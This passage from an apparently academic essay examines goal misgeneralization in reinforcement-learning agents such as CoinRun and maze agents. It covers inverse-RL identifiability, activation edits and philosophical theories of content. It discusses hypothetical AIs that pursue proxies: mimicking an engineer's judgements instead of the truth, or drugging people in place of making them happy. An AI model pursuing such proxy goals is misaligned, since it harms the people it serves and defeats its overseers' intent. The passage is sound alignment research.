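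Suppose the mouse that runs on thousands of rules was trained in varied mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When the cheese moves, the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner. Its failure has the causes that Langosco and colleagues describe, and if reaching the wrong place did damage, it would do as much damage as a mouse with stored coordinates. But it has no separate goal to correct. The conclusion that goal failure is a natural category can therefore be true at only the weakest grade. Langosco and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they point out that goal failure can occur in a network that has not learned to optimize anything internally.

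### A planner with the joint built in

In some agents the split is a joint because engineers put it there. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a planner that uses two learned models:

- a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each next state s after the agent takes action a in the previous state;
- a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward r in a given state.

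The planner uses the transition model to predict where possible sequences of actions would lead, and the reward model to score the results.

Ngo and colleagues point out that a better transition model would probably reduce capability failures but could make goal failures worse if the reward model is systematically biased. For example, a mouse might have a reward model that gives a high score to the corner instead of the cheese, and a transition model that is wrong about some of the walls. It would often get stuck. If engineers corrected the transition model, it would reach the corner every time. To fix that, they would have to change the reward model, which they could do without changing what the mouse knows about walls. Goal and skill are in separate parts of this mouse, so the engineers can use the distinction to decide which part to repair.

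PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works roughly this way, but it also has a third learned model, which infers the current state from past observations and actions. At each step, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the total reward from each, and uses these predictions to refine its plan. The transition model and the reward model both take the inferred state as input, so if an unfamiliar kind of image corrupts that state, PlaNet may misjudge both where its actions lead and how good the outcomes are. There is a joint between the transition and reward models, but it does not divide the state model they share.

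A component's label is also weak evidence of what it has learned. Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned, and they would count the contents of its reward model as goals only where it had learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. Woodward similarly complains that psychologists' diagrams of the mind rarely come with convincing evidence that anyone could change one box independently of the rest.

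The joint is less clean in planners that score plans with a learned value function, which estimates all the reward still to come. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and loses a tenth of its remaining value for every step needed to reach it. From three steps away, its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If a new wall lengthens the route to nine steps, the value falls to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, although the goal has not changed. The value function combines what the mouse pursues with how hard it is to reach, so engineers who replaced the function would also replace some of the mouse's knowledge of the maze.

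The agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments are model-free, meaning they were not given separate models of transitions and reward. Ngo and colleagues say the planner offers "useful intuitions" but that such policies need a broader concept. They define an internally represented goal as either an explicit reward model or a learned representation that plays an analogous role. In their view, a single network could plan towards such a goal using outcomes and predictions represented implicitly in its weights and activations. They call the extent to which existing model-free policies do this an open question, but cite signs that the ingredients can arise. For example, agents in a simple car-racing game learned to predict the results of their actions although they were rewarded only for driving well. The planner shows that a network can have the joint, but doesn't show that ordinary training will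 produce it.

### What would support each grade

| Grade | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Ablating one part removes or changes the target, but the agent still reaches targets supplied from outside. Ablating another part spoils its route-finding whatever the target. | Every ablation that disturbs the target also spoils the skill. |
| Separate variables | One activation edit sends the agent to a new target with its usual skill. Another reduces its skill without changing its target. | Every edit that changes the target also makes the agent clumsy. |
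| Useful pattern | A short description of the agent's goals predicts its choices in new situations. | The description needs almost as many exceptions as there are choices. |

Showing that goals and capabilities depend on separate parts of a network requires what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which removing one part disrupts the goal but spares the capabilities, and removing another part does the reverse. Redundancy complicates this test, as it does any ablation, because a second copy of what researchers removed could hide the removed part's role.

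Evidence for separate variables is much stronger if the edits work for many targets, including places the agent had no reason to visit in training. An edit that only switches the mouse between two familiar corners might be selecting one of two complete routines, each with its own goal and skills. A successful probe is not enough either, since it does not test whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

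The success of Brown and Young's preference scores is good evidence of a useful pattern, but it doesn't establish or rule out either of the stronger grades. It is harder to show that an agent has only a useful pattern, because researchers who fail to find a goal variable may just have tried the wrong combinations of activations. They would have a much better case if they could explain how the network produces its behaviour without such a variable, as we can for the mouse that runs on rules.

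## Goal, belief and skill: why behaviour fixes only the combination

Evidence that goal failure and capability failure are separate inside a network has to come from changing the network, because watching an agent, however long, does not by itself separate its goal from its competence. The same behaviour can come from one goal pursued well, from the opposite goal pursued badly, or from a goal pursued well on the basis of a false belief. An observer can tell these apart only by assuming something about the agent that its behaviour does not show.

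### An agent that always goes right

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. Wherever it starts, it goes right until it reaches the end wall, and then stays there. We can start it from every square as often as we like, so we know its policy completely.

The agent may want to be at the right end and plan well. If its reward at each step is the number of the square it is in, going right earns the most. Or it may want to be at the left end and plan perversely. If the sign of the reward is reversed, so that the left end is worth 2 and the right end −2, and the agent always picks the plan that earns least, it still goes right. Or it may want a coin and wrongly believe that the coin is on the right.

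If the designers wanted the agent at the left end, this is a goal failure under the first explanation, while under the second the agent has the intended goal but its planning is faulty. Langosco and colleagues' calculation would give more weight to the first explanation, but only because the agents in its mixture tend to act in ways that earn them reward, which leaves out perverse planners.

### Planners, rewards and simplicity

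Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in general. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and they were mainly concerned with inferring what people want. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

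p(R) = π

For every policy and every reward function, some planner outputs that policy when given that reward function. One such planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. Knowing a policy completely therefore rules out no reward function.

Three compatible pairs are available for any policy, and none is a sensible account of an agent:

- **(p_π, 0)**: the planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The corridor agent wants nothing and goes right regardless.
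- **(p_g, R_π)**: the planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 for whatever action π would take and 0 for any other. The agent likes moving right for its own sake.
- **(−p_g, −R_π)**: the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward has the opposite sign. The agent dislikes moving right and always does what it dislikes most.

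The usual response to an excess of explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue that this does not help:

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to output π.
2. Another short addition turns π into any of the three pairs above.
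3. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The same reasoning applies to opposite goals. If −p is the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before acting on it, then −p(−R) = p(R). So if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) does too. The two pairs differ only by a couple of minus signs, so they are almost equally simple, and choosing the simpler explanation can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

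To conclude that simplicity misleads us, we must also show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair must include how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, and that the policy does not contain this information. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes what people would pay, but calling the digits' effect a bias rather than an odd taste requires a judgement about rationality.

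The conjecture is less convincing for artificial agents. The shortest program for an agent's behaviour might be one that runs its real planner on its real reward function, particularly if engineers built the agent that way. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to be constructed from the policy. But this doesn't distinguish a pair from its opposite, since "maximize R" and "minimize −R" are about equally long. So even if we reject the conjecture, simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse explanation of the corridor agent.

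Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Without these assumptions, someone who acts on an inferred reward function cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible, where regret is the difference between the most reward they could have got and the reward they get.

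### Belief as a third unknown

In this scheme, a planner includes both the agent's false beliefs and its faulty reasoning. Someone repairing an agent would want to tell the two apart, because more accurate information might correct a false belief but would not fix faulty reasoning.

Suppose there is a coin at one end of the corridor, and the agent cannot see it. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the coin's being on the right, and v the value it places on the coin, which is negative if it prefers to avoid coins. The expected value of going right is vq, and that of going left is v(1 − q). Going right is better by

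vq − v(1 − q) = v(2q − 1)

Finally, let s be 1 if the agent chooses the option it expects to be better and −1 if it chooses the worse one. The agent goes right whenever s · v · (2q − 1) is positive. There are four ways for this to happen:

| Skill (s) | Value of the coin (v) | Where it thinks the coin is | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better option | Positive | Right | It seeks the coin competently |
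| Chooses the better option | Negative | Left | It avoids the coin competently |
| Chooses the worse option | Positive | Left | It wants the coin but plans perversely |
| Chooses the worse option | Negative | Right | It wants to avoid the coin but plans perversely |

An agent's behaviour shows only the combined effect of its beliefs, goal and planning. If the coin is on the left and the agent goes right, the mistake could be in any of the three.

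Even when the coin is visible, behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent is seeking it. Suppose the agent goes to whichever end of the corridor has the coin. It looks like a competent coin-seeker, but an agent that avoids coins and always believes the coin is at the opposite end would do the same. No arrangement of coins in the corridor would distinguish the two. We are right to dismiss the second explanation, because a belief so reliably wrong would be bizarre, but we are relying on an assumption about beliefs rather than on anything the agent did.

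Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network to infer beliefs and desires together from the movements of simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians choose among 24 places, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. Each pedestrian's preferences are fixed, so if one stops going to a favourite place, the network can take this as evidence that they believe it has closed rather than that they have lost interest. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. To narrow these down, they trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which the simulator supplied, and assumed that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route.

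### Varying the environment

Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals that had coincided in training, and further experiments of this kind can separate many more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. The first is representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes none of an agent's choices, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences. The second is experimental. Two different sets of preferences can lead to the same choices in the environment observed but to different choices in another.

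In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square, x. It might care only about x, or also about another square, y, on one of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out whether y matters to the agent and how much. This agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short procedure recovers the reward of every state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose in each pair whether to stay or switch. The preferred states go on to the next round, so finding the best of 64 states takes only six rounds, and a similar contest finds the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On a scale where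 the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, an agent that is indifferent at α = 0.25 values the state at 0.75. The experimenter can halve the range for α with each experiment and test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

This answers the problem of experimental ambiguity, but it assumes throughout that the agent behaves optimally. If an agent always chose the worst option, the procedure would mistake its worst state for its best and reverse every reward, assigning 0.25 to a state the agent values at 0.75. More experiments would not reveal the error, because this agent behaves in every environment like an optimal agent with the opposite preferences. The procedure also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. If the agent misjudges the odds of a gamble, the experimenter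 will mistake its false belief for a preference.

### What behaviour reveals when beliefs may be wrong

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, hold the goal and the skill fixed and leave the belief unknown. Their agent uses a world model, which is a set of causal relationships, to predict the results of its actions, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They first assume that the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment, then ask what an observer can infer about the agent's decisions elsewhere.

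In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40 percent of patients have a blood pressure level labelled Z = 1. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system is then used on patients taking another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to Z = 1. Two world models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for these new patients. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80 percent and treatment 0 for 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

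The observer can still work out how far the system might favour either treatment. For the 40 percent of patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway, the training data determine the outcomes, which contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. The other 60 percent never had Z = 1 in training, so the system might believe anything about how they would respond, and they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total advantage the system expects from treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

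If Z had been 1 for 80 percent of patients, with the same success rates, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.6, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. By the same arithmetic, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1 in a situation that never arose in training. Tests for goal misgeneralization usually create such situations, as in CoinRun. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision.

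The range widens under weaker assumptions. If the system's model of the training environment may be slightly wrong, the lower limit in the medical example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system pursues a proxy for the patient's health, and we assume only that the proxy is satisfied at least 90 percent of the time when the patient does well, the limit falls to −0.64. If we assume nothing about how the proxy relates to health, it falls to −1, and we can no longer infer anything from the system's behaviour about what it will do. These results are useful for ruling out dangerous actions when we don't know exactly what an agent believes, but they are much less useful when we don't know its goal either.

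### Whether very capable agents are easier to read

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe how a policy, a goal and a world model can each be derived from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. They add the third derivation, which gets a world model from a policy and a goal.

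Their agent can follow instructions to reach a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By repeatedly offering it a choice between two incompatible goals, a researcher can learn which one is easier to achieve, and hence estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent (δ = 0) and an event with P = 0.5, the limit is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. An agent that can handle only immediate goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Because the result holds for any agent architecture, it shows only that the world model can be recovered from the policy as a whole. The model need not occupy a separate part of the network.

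Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier proved a related result for agents that adapt to many changes in their environment. If such an agent has low regret after every change in a large set, its policies determine an approximately correct causal model of the environment, and the model becomes exact as regret falls to zero. This suggests a way to separate belief from goal in very capable agents. If an agent could not be so capable without an accurate world model, a false model is not a plausible explanation of its failures, so the fault must lie in its goal.

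Friedl and colleagues use the theorem in this way, and also describe how the wrong goal can arise. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then require the same answers in training, but different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. They show only that this is possible, not that it is likely, since real training methods favour some goals over others.

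The separation of belief from goal is incomplete because Richens and Everitt assume that we know the agent's utility function, a limitation that Friedl and colleagues point out. An agent is capable only relative to some goal. The agent that wants to avoid coins but always believes they are at the opposite end is perfectly capable if we say its goal is to get coins, and incapable if we say its goal is to avoid them. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't determine which description to use. It implies that the agent has an accurate world model under the first description, and it doesn't apply under the second.

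An accurate world model also doesn't guarantee true beliefs about a particular case. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time. The referee may understand their reliability perfectly and still make a wrong call when they err. A very capable agent might similarly head right because misleading evidence suggested that the coin was there. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment it faces, so it does not apply directly to a mouse moving through a maze.

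### What the inside of a network adds

There can still be a fact about an agent's goal even when its behaviour doesn't settle what the goal is. Two agents could each have a reward model that is separate from its planner. One planner maximizes a reward for being on the right, and the other minimizes a reward for being on the left, so the agents behave identically in every corridor. But if engineers gave both agents a new reward model that values a coin, the maximizer would fetch the coin and the minimizer would move away from it. Their mechanisms differed before the change, and that difference matters to anyone trying to repair them.

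Looking inside the network can also rule out explanations that fit the agent's behaviour. If a researcher finds only a rule to go right, and nothing that affects the agent's moves depends on a coin or where it might be, they can reject the explanation that the agent wants a coin and falsely believes it is to the right.

Deciding what to call the things we find is harder. Suppose a network contains two activations, a and b, and goes right whenever a × b is positive. Swapping a and b leaves this formula unchanged, so we can't tell from it which is the belief and which is the goal. If a changes sign when the coin moves and b stays the same, we would naturally call a the belief, because we expect beliefs to respond to evidence more readily than goals do. This is again an assumption about beliefs and goals, applied to activations instead of behaviour. It can fail when a goal is defined in terms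 of what the agent perceives. Probing for beliefs also requires choosing what counts as a belief.

Activation edits make these labels testable. If a researcher fixes a at one value, the agent should go to the same end wherever the coin is. If they reverse b instead, it should always go to the end without the coin. These results would show that the two activations do different jobs, which watching the unedited agent could not show. But reversing b could count either as giving the agent a new goal or as making it pursue the old one perversely. If no other variable in the network could separate these descriptions, they differ only in wording.

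## Hard case: an agent that mistakes which object is the goal

An agent that runs past the right object may have failed to recognize it, or may have recognized it but pursued a different goal. Langosco and colleagues suggested that their CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". That sounds like a failure of perception, but they classified the agent's behavior as goal misgeneralization. Later accounts can leave out recognition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, says the agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level".

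Langosco and colleagues take capabilities to correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Knowing how far a jump will carry the agent is a capability, while knowing that coins bring reward is part of its goal. Under these definitions, an agent that can't recognize the coin has a faulty goal, because it misunderstands where reward comes from. The definitions are reasonable, but they split vision between the two categories. Recognizing a buzzsaw counts as a capability and recognizing the coin counts as part of the goal, although in *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues found detectors for both in a single layer of their network.

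Shah and colleagues apply the idea of goal misgeneralization even to image classifiers. One classifier learned to call an animal a wolf whenever the picture contained snow, and they interpret this as the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. A classifier only recognizes things, so on this reading its recognition mistakes can count as wrong goals.

### Three explanations for ignoring the coin

In training, the coin was always beside the end wall, so the CoinRun agent could collect it just by running right and avoiding obstacles. The agent might be blind to coins, with no representation of them at all. It might instead be context-bound, representing a coin only near the end wall because the pattern it learned to detect includes the wall. Or it might be indifferent, detecting coins everywhere but having no tendency to move towards them.

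These explanations make different predictions about the network when the coin is in the middle of a level:

| Explanation | Activations in response to the coin | Effect of strengthening the network's coin signal |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None that distinguish coins from similar patches of colour | There is no coin signal to strengthen |
| Context-bound | The ones that mark a coin at the end wall stay quiet | The agent turns towards the coin |
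| Indifferent | The same ones that mark a coin at the end wall | The agent keeps going right |

The agent's path may not reveal whether it is context-bound or indifferent. Suppose that

pull of the coin = d × g

where d is how strongly the network registers the coin, on a scale where a coin beside the end wall scores 1, and g is how strongly a coin that scores 1 attracts the agent. Suppose also that the agent has a constant pull of 0.5 towards the right. A context-bound agent might have d = 0.1 and g = 1 in the middle of a level, and an indifferent agent d = 1 and g = 0.1. In both cases the pull of the coin is 0.1, so both agents run past it. If a researcher used an activation edit to raise d to 1, the pull would rise to 1 in the context-bound agent, which would go for the coin. The indifferent agent would carry on as before, because its d was already 1.

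The repair depends on where the fault lies. Better vision would make the context-bound agent pursue the intended goal, but it would not help the indifferent agent.

### What the CoinRun experiments found

Langosco and colleagues examined 950 images, with and without a visible coin, and found that the coin had no discernible effect on the value estimate at any stage of a level. If the estimate depended on a context-bound coin detector, it should have risen when a coin appeared beside the end wall. The result therefore counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the estimate may already have been so high near the wall that a coin could add little.

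The result also concerns only the value estimate, which does not choose the agent's moves and followed a different proxy from the one the policy followed. The value estimate and the policy both take their input from the same convolutional layers, which apply learned filters to the image. Those layers could contain a coin detector that the value estimate does not use.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how sensitive the value estimate is to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin too, so the researchers concluded that the coin might be somewhat important. This is compatible with the comparison of 950 images, because an attribution map measures the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, not the effect of removing the coin. The maps are also hard to interpret. Buzzsaws sometimes appeared to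 raise the value estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect, not its direction.

Even Langosco and colleagues' agents that had trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. This is some evidence that the agents were neither completely blind nor completely indifferent to the coin. But making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward of Shah and colleagues' agents, averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, and Shah and colleagues concluded that their agents collected coins only by accident. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, so their agents may really have differed.

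The agents learned to pursue the coin when its position varied only a little in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels made a large difference, and that doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also did well when it was placed anywhere in the level.

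The researchers got the 2 percent result by training new agents on the mixed levels instead of retraining the original one, so it doesn't support the idea that the original agent could already detect coins and needed only a little more training to pursue them. The varied levels may have taught the new agents to detect coins, to go towards coins they would have detected anyway, or both.

Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun network in more detail. It had trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found a feature, meaning a weighted combination of channels, that responded strongly to coins and usually raised the value estimate. When the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown patch of background for a coin, its estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. This network could clearly detect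 coins. The patch was next to a wall, as we would expect if the wall were part of the learned pattern, but a single incident is weak evidence for that.

Ordinary training levels don't determine how much weight a network gives to the coin. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. A network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two networks would give the same estimates throughout training. But a coin in the middle of a level would add 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second, and a wall without a coin would raise the first network's estimate and lower the second's.

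Researchers later ran Hilton and colleagues' network in levels with randomly placed coins. The network ignored the coin and reached it only by accident, and the coin generally no longer appeared to raise the value estimate. This could have happened because the coin feature responded less strongly, which would make the network context-bound, or because later layers gave the feature less weight, which would make the network closer to indifferent. The test didn't distinguish these possibilities. The levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.

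The agent is always in the centre of the image, and touching the coin ends the level, so in training a coin never appears behind the agent, in the left half of the image. An agent that runs past a coin might therefore fail to turn back because it doesn't respond to a coin behind it, even if it can recognize the same coin ahead of it.

The coin probably had a weak effect on at least some of these agents, but we don't know whether they detected it poorly or detected it and were only weakly drawn to it. The second explanation is plausible, since the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied has channels that track the cheese, yet it sometimes goes to the corner instead.

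### The yellow gem and the frog

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They placed the line at random, so the agent could not rely on position. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent may have mistaken the gem for the object it had learned to seek, or it may have learned to seek yellow things and made no mistake.

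Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is often a fly, but a frog will also snap at a pellet an experimenter throws past it. Does the frog misperceive the pellet as a fly, or does it correctly perceive a small, dark, moving thing that isn't food?

The example belongs to a debate about what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. On the simplest causal theory, a mental representation is about whatever causes it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since paper as well as cats can cause this representation, the simple theory implies that it is about cats or crumpled paper, and so that the person made no mistake. This is called the disjunction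 problem, after the unwanted "or". The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with its best-known form, from 1984.

The coin feature raises the same problem. Its activation on the patch of background was a mistake only if the feature represents coins, and not if it represents yellow-brown curves next to walls.

Teleological theories try to solve the problem by appealing to function. Roughly, what a representation is about depends on what natural selection or learning favoured it for, so it can be wrong on a particular occasion. A network's function would come from its training. Fodor objected that functions can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at either is then equally useful, and we can describe the function either way. Fodor knew that such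 a perfect match was unrealistic for frogs, but there was one in CoinRun's training, where the coin was at the end of every level.

The usual reply is that selection depends on what caused the success. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts are for pumping. Similarly, touching the coin triggered the reward and approaching the wall did not, so training favoured getting coins. This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties played a causal role. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and the agent may likewise have got its coins by responding to walls.

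### Three answers and what they imply for a network

Ruth Millikan works out what a representation means by looking at the systems that use it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, and that it succeeded in the past because food was present when the signal occurred. The signal therefore means that there is frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. In CoinRun, the later layers use signals from the earlier ones to choose moves, and these moves earned reward only when they led to a coin. A signal that sends the agent towards a bare wall would then mean something like "coin this way" and would be false, so the agent's apparent goal failure would be a misperception.

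If we extend this approach to goals, it rules out goal failure whenever the reward was correct. David Papineau holds that a desire is for whichever effect led past selection to favour it. For a learned desire, that is whatever brought reward. Only the coin brought reward in CoinRun, so by this standard the agent would still want the coin even if it reliably ran past it. But researchers use the term "goal failure" precisely for agents that fail despite a correct reward.

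Karen Neander argues that a perceptual signal represents what the system evolved to respond to. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so its signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore perceived correctly, while a frog with brain damage that snaps at its own limbs has misperceived. On this view, the signal that leads the maze agent to the gem could mean "something yellow". If so, the agent's perception would be accurate, and we would have to look for the fault in what it pursues.

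Paul Pietroski's invented example of the kimu shows how far apart these answers are. The kimu are creatures with a mutation that makes them respond to red, and every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would go to it. Millikan accepts her theory's implication that the kimu's signal represents a place with fewer snorf, so the signal would be false at the flag. On Neander's account the signal represents red, so the kimu would perceive the flag correctly. Much like the CoinRun agent, the kimu skilfully pursue something that used to coincide with what selection favoured.

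Fred Dretske held that a representation is about whatever it has the function of indicating, but he worried that some representations have no definite content. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the oxygen-free sediment they need to survive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. We can say that the magnets wrongly indicated oxygen-free water or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that definite content requires an ability to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be what the representation is about. He later dropped this as a general requirement.

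Once training ends and its weights are fixed, a network can't learn new cues, so by Dretske's 1986 standard it may not represent coins in particular. Barry Loewer raised a similar objection about animals, whose learning ends at death and leaves each with a finite list of cues. Varied training would still matter in practice, because an agent that had learned to find coins beside walls, on platforms and behind boxes would rely on cues with little in common except the coin. That would give us a better reason to say that it represents coins.

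*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no existing solution to the frog problem is convincing. Some philosophers accept the ambiguity. Bergman, for example, compares it to ordinary vagueness and thinks human beliefs need not share it.

Whichever theory is right about frogs, Millikan's account can't be used to separate goal failure from capability failure inside a network. Suppose a programmer had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the place beside the end wall instead of for touching the coin. Every reward in the ordinary training levels would have been the same, and with the same random choices during training, so would the final weights. Yet on Millikan's account, the original network's signals would be about coins and the other's about the end of the level, so only the original would be misperceiving in the test levels. That difference lies in the networks'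 histories, and no activation edit could reveal it. Neander's account is more useful here because it ties content to what the network responds to, which is the same in both.

### A wrong concept or a mixture of motives

People who work on AI risk have debated a related distinction. Suppose developers train an AI to make people happy. It might learn a single concept that resembles happiness but also covers people who sit in cells on a constant supply of opiates. Or it might have no such concept and pursue a mixture of things that made people happy in training but stop doing so when circumstances change. Developers would fix the first AI by correcting its concept, but they would first have to get the second to care about one thing in particular.

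The argument for separating the two is that "misgeneralization" suggests that the AI extended a concept wrongly, and the AI with mixed motives never had the concept. Similarly, evolution never made leaving many descendants a goal that humans held, so they didn't invent contraception because of a misunderstanding of that idea. Ngo and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" broadly enough to cover both AIs. A more intelligent AI might well understand what we mean by happiness and still pursue something else, but grouping the two together could encourage people to think that this understanding would prevent the problem.

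Critics reply that both AIs have the wrong goal, and that a single strange concept differs from many competing motives only in degree. What counts as one concept may also depend on the vocabulary we use to describe it. Others point out that if drugging people would have earned full reward in training, the fault lies in the reward, not in how the AI generalized. Defenders of the term "misgeneralization" say it refers to the goal we attribute to a system to explain its behaviour, not to a concept inside it.

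The earlier formula suggests that the critics are right when d and g both have intermediate values, but wrong when one is high and the other low. If d = 0.1 and g = 1, correcting the agent's recognition of coins is enough. If d = 1 and g = 0.1, the same correction achieves nothing, so these are different faults that need different repairs. But if d and g are both 0.3, the pull of the coin is 0.09, and raising either number to 1 brings it only to 0.3, still less than the 0.5 that draws the agent to the right. Raising both to 1 would work. This agent recognizes the coin poorly and also gives it little weight, so there is no good way to say which is the real fault.

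### What the formal definitions say

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition classifies blind, context-bound and indifferent agents the same way if they take the same path. All three get low reward, so they all show goal failure if an agent heading for the end of the level explains that path better than a device does. But the paper's informal definition also requires that the agent appear to optimize a reward other than the intended one. It is less clear whether the context-bound agent meets this condition, because it would pursue the coin if it recognized it. We could describe it as wanting the coin and mistakenly expecting to find it at the end of the level.

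The calculation can reflect a mistaken belief only if the analyst includes candidate agents that have one. In the gridworld test, every candidate agent knew where its goal was. If an analyst added agents with false beliefs about the coin's position, "wants the coin and thinks it is at the end" would fit the policy's path about as well as "wants to reach the end". The policy would still count as an agent with low reward, and so as a goal failure, but the calculation would no longer show that its goal was wrong.

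Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the agent shows goal failure depends on how quickly it could learn to collect coins in the new levels. An indifferent agent already detects the coins and might need only stronger connections between its coin signal and its moves. A context-bound agent would have to learn to detect coins when the wall is absent, which might also be quick. If so, both agents would be capable of the intended goal and both would show goal failure, even though the context-bound agent's fault is in its perception.

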